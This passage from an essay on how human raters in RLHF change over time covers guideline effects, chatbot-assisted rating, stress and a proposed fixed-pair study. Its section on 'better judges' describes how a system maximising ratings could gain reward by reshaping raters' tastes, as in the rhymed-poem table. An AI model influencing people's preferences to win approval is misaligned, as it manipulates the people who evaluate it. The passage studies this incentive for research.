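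Such guidance can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, a question meant to encourage a third measure significantly moved people towards regret instead. And raters who follow the assumed formula more closely don't always train a system better. When people were taught to use partial return, the rewards learned from their choices led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the true rewards from such choices.

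These experiments involve sequences of moves, whereas most RLHF for chat models treats a whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the measures. But the sensitivity to wording and teaching seriously complicates the search for drift. Developers often revise their guidelines between rounds, and a change in ratings may come from the new guideline instead of the new policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their responses would train a system, because they wanted to teach it particular norms.

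### Raters who ask a chatbot

A person's ratings can also change when they start using a language model to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a summarising task soon after ChatGPT appeared. They used keystroke data and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

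Later estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people in each group, and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific appeared to have used a model for a written answer, compared with more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. All participants had an approval rate above 98 per cent on their platform, so a high approval rate did not guarantee that a person had written the answers.

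*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* supports the lower figure for Prolific. It reports keystroke data from 928 participants in May to July 2025, about 9 per cent of whom submitted text that they had probably not typed themselves. Self-reported use is higher but covers a longer period. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 per cent of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The survey covered about 800 Prolific users, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

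All these studies asked people to write, whereas a rater mostly clicks. Clicking takes less effort than writing, so raters may have less reason to use a chatbot. But a rater who pastes two long answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves no suspicious text behind. The rate of chatbot use among raters could therefore be higher or lower than the survey figures. Developers of reward models have at least had to consider the matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) mentions that the guidelines for its human annotators contained sentences about using language models, and that the team removed these before giving the guidelines to model judges.

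Even a small share of delegated ratings could substantially change a policy's behaviour. Suppose raters are indifferent between rhymed and unrhymed poems, but 9 per cent of the comparisons come from a chatbot that picks the rhymed poem 80 per cent of the time. Rhymed poems then win 52.7 per cent of all comparisons, which gives them a reward advantage of about 0.11. With the penalty weight of 0.05 used in earlier examples, training multiplies the odds of rhyme by nearly nine, so a policy that rhymed half the time ends up rhyming about 90 per cent of the time.

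If that chatbot is an earlier version of the policy, its preferences enter the reward that trains the later version. That would be co-adaptation, even though no person's taste has changed. When the developer updates the chatbot, the rater's apparent standards also change suddenly.

Discouraging AI use can work. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI appeared to use it. However, blocking copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. The researchers could not confirm who had used a model, so these results depend on how reliable their signs of AI use were.

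### Vocabulary and taste after ChatGPT

People who never delegate their ratings still read a great deal of model-written text, which may affect what they like. The best-known evidence concerns vocabulary. Xu and Malkin cite a study of spoken communication in which Yakura and colleagues observed that people had become more likely to use words that language models favour, such as "delve".

People who use a word more often don't necessarily prefer answers that contain it, and influence may also run from people to models. Juzek and Ward point out that almost all the words that models overuse were already becoming more common before language models arrived. Raters tend to be young, so models may have picked up and accelerated a change in English that had already begun among younger people. *Artificial Epanorthosis* also describes a taste that at least partly predates models. It traces their habit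 of correcting a phrase for emphasis partly to advertising copy and motivational posts in the training data, where the figure tends to accompany high engagement.

Familiarity can also make people dislike a word. Juzek and Ward's participants slightly preferred abstracts with more overused words, but not when those abstracts contained "nuanced". They chose these abstracts 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Perhaps they recognised the word as a sign of machine writing. The researchers had already removed "delve" and 20 other notorious words from the experiment because of the public backlash against them.

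If readers do tire of a model's favourite words, new comparisons could correct its overuse of them. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and judging by the overall average, it appears to rest on about eight of the 30 pairs. They also tested people only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the same readers had ever liked the word "nuanced".

People who have never read chatbot prose would be hard to find. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 92.7 per cent of its respondents had used a language model, and about 73 per cent of those users did so at least once a week. More than half of the regular users had started over a year earlier. A newly hired rater has therefore already read chatbot prose, so comparing new raters with experienced ones would miss any change that both groups had already undergone as users.

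### Stress and distress at work

Working conditions may also change how raters judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who are under sustained stress, or repeatedly exposed to distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper contains a hypothesis, an audit framework and a plan for a pilot study. It has no results and is not evidence about any deployed model.

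Let $p_0$ be the usual chance that raters prefer the comforting answer, $f$ the share of ratings made under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain raises that chance. Over all ratings, the chance becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20 per cent of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those cases. The overall rate therefore rises by 3 points, from 50 to 53 per cent. This gives comforting answers a reward advantage of 0.12, which training can then amplify.

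Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also change together. If a workforce of $N$ people consists of groups of $n$, and judgements within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of effectively independent raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. It can also cause quality checks based on disagreement to miss the shift, because raters affected by strain in the same way still agree with one another. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so these figures are illustrative.

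The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. Some raters may move between those jobs and preference comparisons, or compare answers written for people in crisis, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about preference work.

The planned pilot is meant to check that the measurements work. It would collect 3,000 answers, five to each of 200 prompts from each of three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The results couldn't show what stress does to human raters, because GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons in that model's preference training.

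A more direct prediction is that a rater prefers unconditional validation more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires companies' records of individual raters. The prediction would lose support if ratings stayed stable after controlling for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. Even if it is correct, the cause would usually be working conditions, so the signal would drift without the policy influencing the raters.

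Tiredness could also keep raters from applying what they have learned. In the driving-game study, people who had learned to calculate regret didn't apply it in a second game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains this. Those participants reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned the simpler measure, but this is weak evidence because each group had only ten people. The control group's choices were also already close to those that regret predicts, which left little room for teaching to have an effect.

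### Better judges, or just different ones?

Some changes in raters are improvements. A rater who has seen many invented references learns to check them, and may reject an answer that would have impressed them a month earlier. OpenAI trained its raters in 2020 to change how they judged. A rule that treated every change as damage would discard this kind of learning.

Where the right answer is known, it is fairly easy to tell whether raters have learned something or only become more tolerant of phrases the current policy uses often, because raters who have learned something choose correctly more often. Where there is no right answer, developers can check whether raters apply the new standard to text by people and other models. A rater who has learned to spot empty sentences should mark them down whoever wrote them. A rater who has only become more tolerant of the current policy's phrases gives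 a worse signal than before.

Asking raters whether they stand by their new judgements helps less than it might seem to, because people whose taste has changed will usually endorse the new taste. Suppose raters give unrhymed poems 0.6 and rhymed ones 0.4. If they read two rounds of rhymed poems, they come to give rhymed poems 0.8 and unrhymed ones 0.2. A policy that never rhymes leaves their taste alone. The total scores over ten rounds depend on which standard applies:

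| Standard | Policy that never rhymes | Policy that always rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' original taste | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Raters' later taste | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Ratings given at the time | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A system that maximised ratings over all ten rounds would choose to rhyme, and part of its reward would come from changing the raters. Judging the system by the raters' original taste would remove that incentive, but would also ignore what they had learned about invented references. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining success when a system can influence preferences. It finds that each either risks encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious.

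Ordinary RLHF has less of this incentive than the example suggests, because the reward model is fixed while the policy trains. The policy may still change how people judge as a side effect. The incentive is stronger if developers reward a system for winning approval from the same users over a long period, because then it can benefit from the tastes it has helped to create.

### The same pairs in every round

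Mixing old pairs into the rating queue can show whether raters have changed, but not why. To find the cause, developers could choose a set of pairs before training begins and have people judge the same pairs in every round, with the same instructions each time. The set should include questions with known answers, text by people and other models, and matched pairs that differ only in a trait the policy might pick up, such as rhyme.

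Long-serving and new raters should both judge the set, but comparing only these two groups cannot separate the effect of the policy from practice or fatigue. A better design randomly divides the long-serving raters in two. Between tests, one half works on answers from the newest policy, while the other does the same amount of work on answers from the original policy. The possible results then have different explanations:

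| Whose choices on the fixed pairs change? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only raters who work on the newest policy | The policy's answers changed them |
| Both groups of long-serving raters, but not new raters | Practice, fatigue or working conditions |
| All three groups | A wider change in taste or in the chatbots that raters consult |
| None | Changes in the reward came from other parts of the process |

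The policy's effect is the change in log-odds in the first group minus the change in the second. Suppose raters who see the newest policy go from choosing rhyme 55 per cent of the time to 62 per cent, while those who see the original policy go from 55 to 56. The effect is then about 0.25 reward points, larger than the original bias towards rhyme.

None of the studies discussed so far follows the same raters through successive policies in this way. OpenAI's 2020 check for drifting standards came close, but OpenAI reported only the overall result. Companies that keep records of individual raters could use them to run a partial check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such records are currently proprietary.

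Cost is not a major obstacle. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between 50 and 55 per cent in a single round takes about 1,560 independent judgements per group. If each person judges 50 pairs and judgements by the same person correlate at 0.05, each group needs about 5,400 judgements from 108 people. At Lambert's estimated prices, three groups would cost roughly $16,000 to $160,000 per round, a small fraction of the cost of Meta's comparisons for Llama 2.

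Keeping the groups intact would be harder. Raters who leave may differ from those who stay, so the analysis should compare each person's choices with their own earlier ones. Raters may also remember a pair and repeat their answer to be consistent, as one of Shankar and colleagues' participants did, so researchers should rotate several equivalent versions of the set.

A rater account may not always belong to the same person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people try to buy and sell accounts for AI-training work, including accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. A sudden change in an account's ratings could mean that it has a new owner, and researchers would have to verify who is rating to rule that out.

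Developers would also have to find out whether raters are consulting a chatbot. If they allow chatbots, they can measure the influence by withholding them from some raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses this approach for a different labelling task. Five people label each of 200 quotations without help, and others label the same quotations while seeing a model's suggestions.
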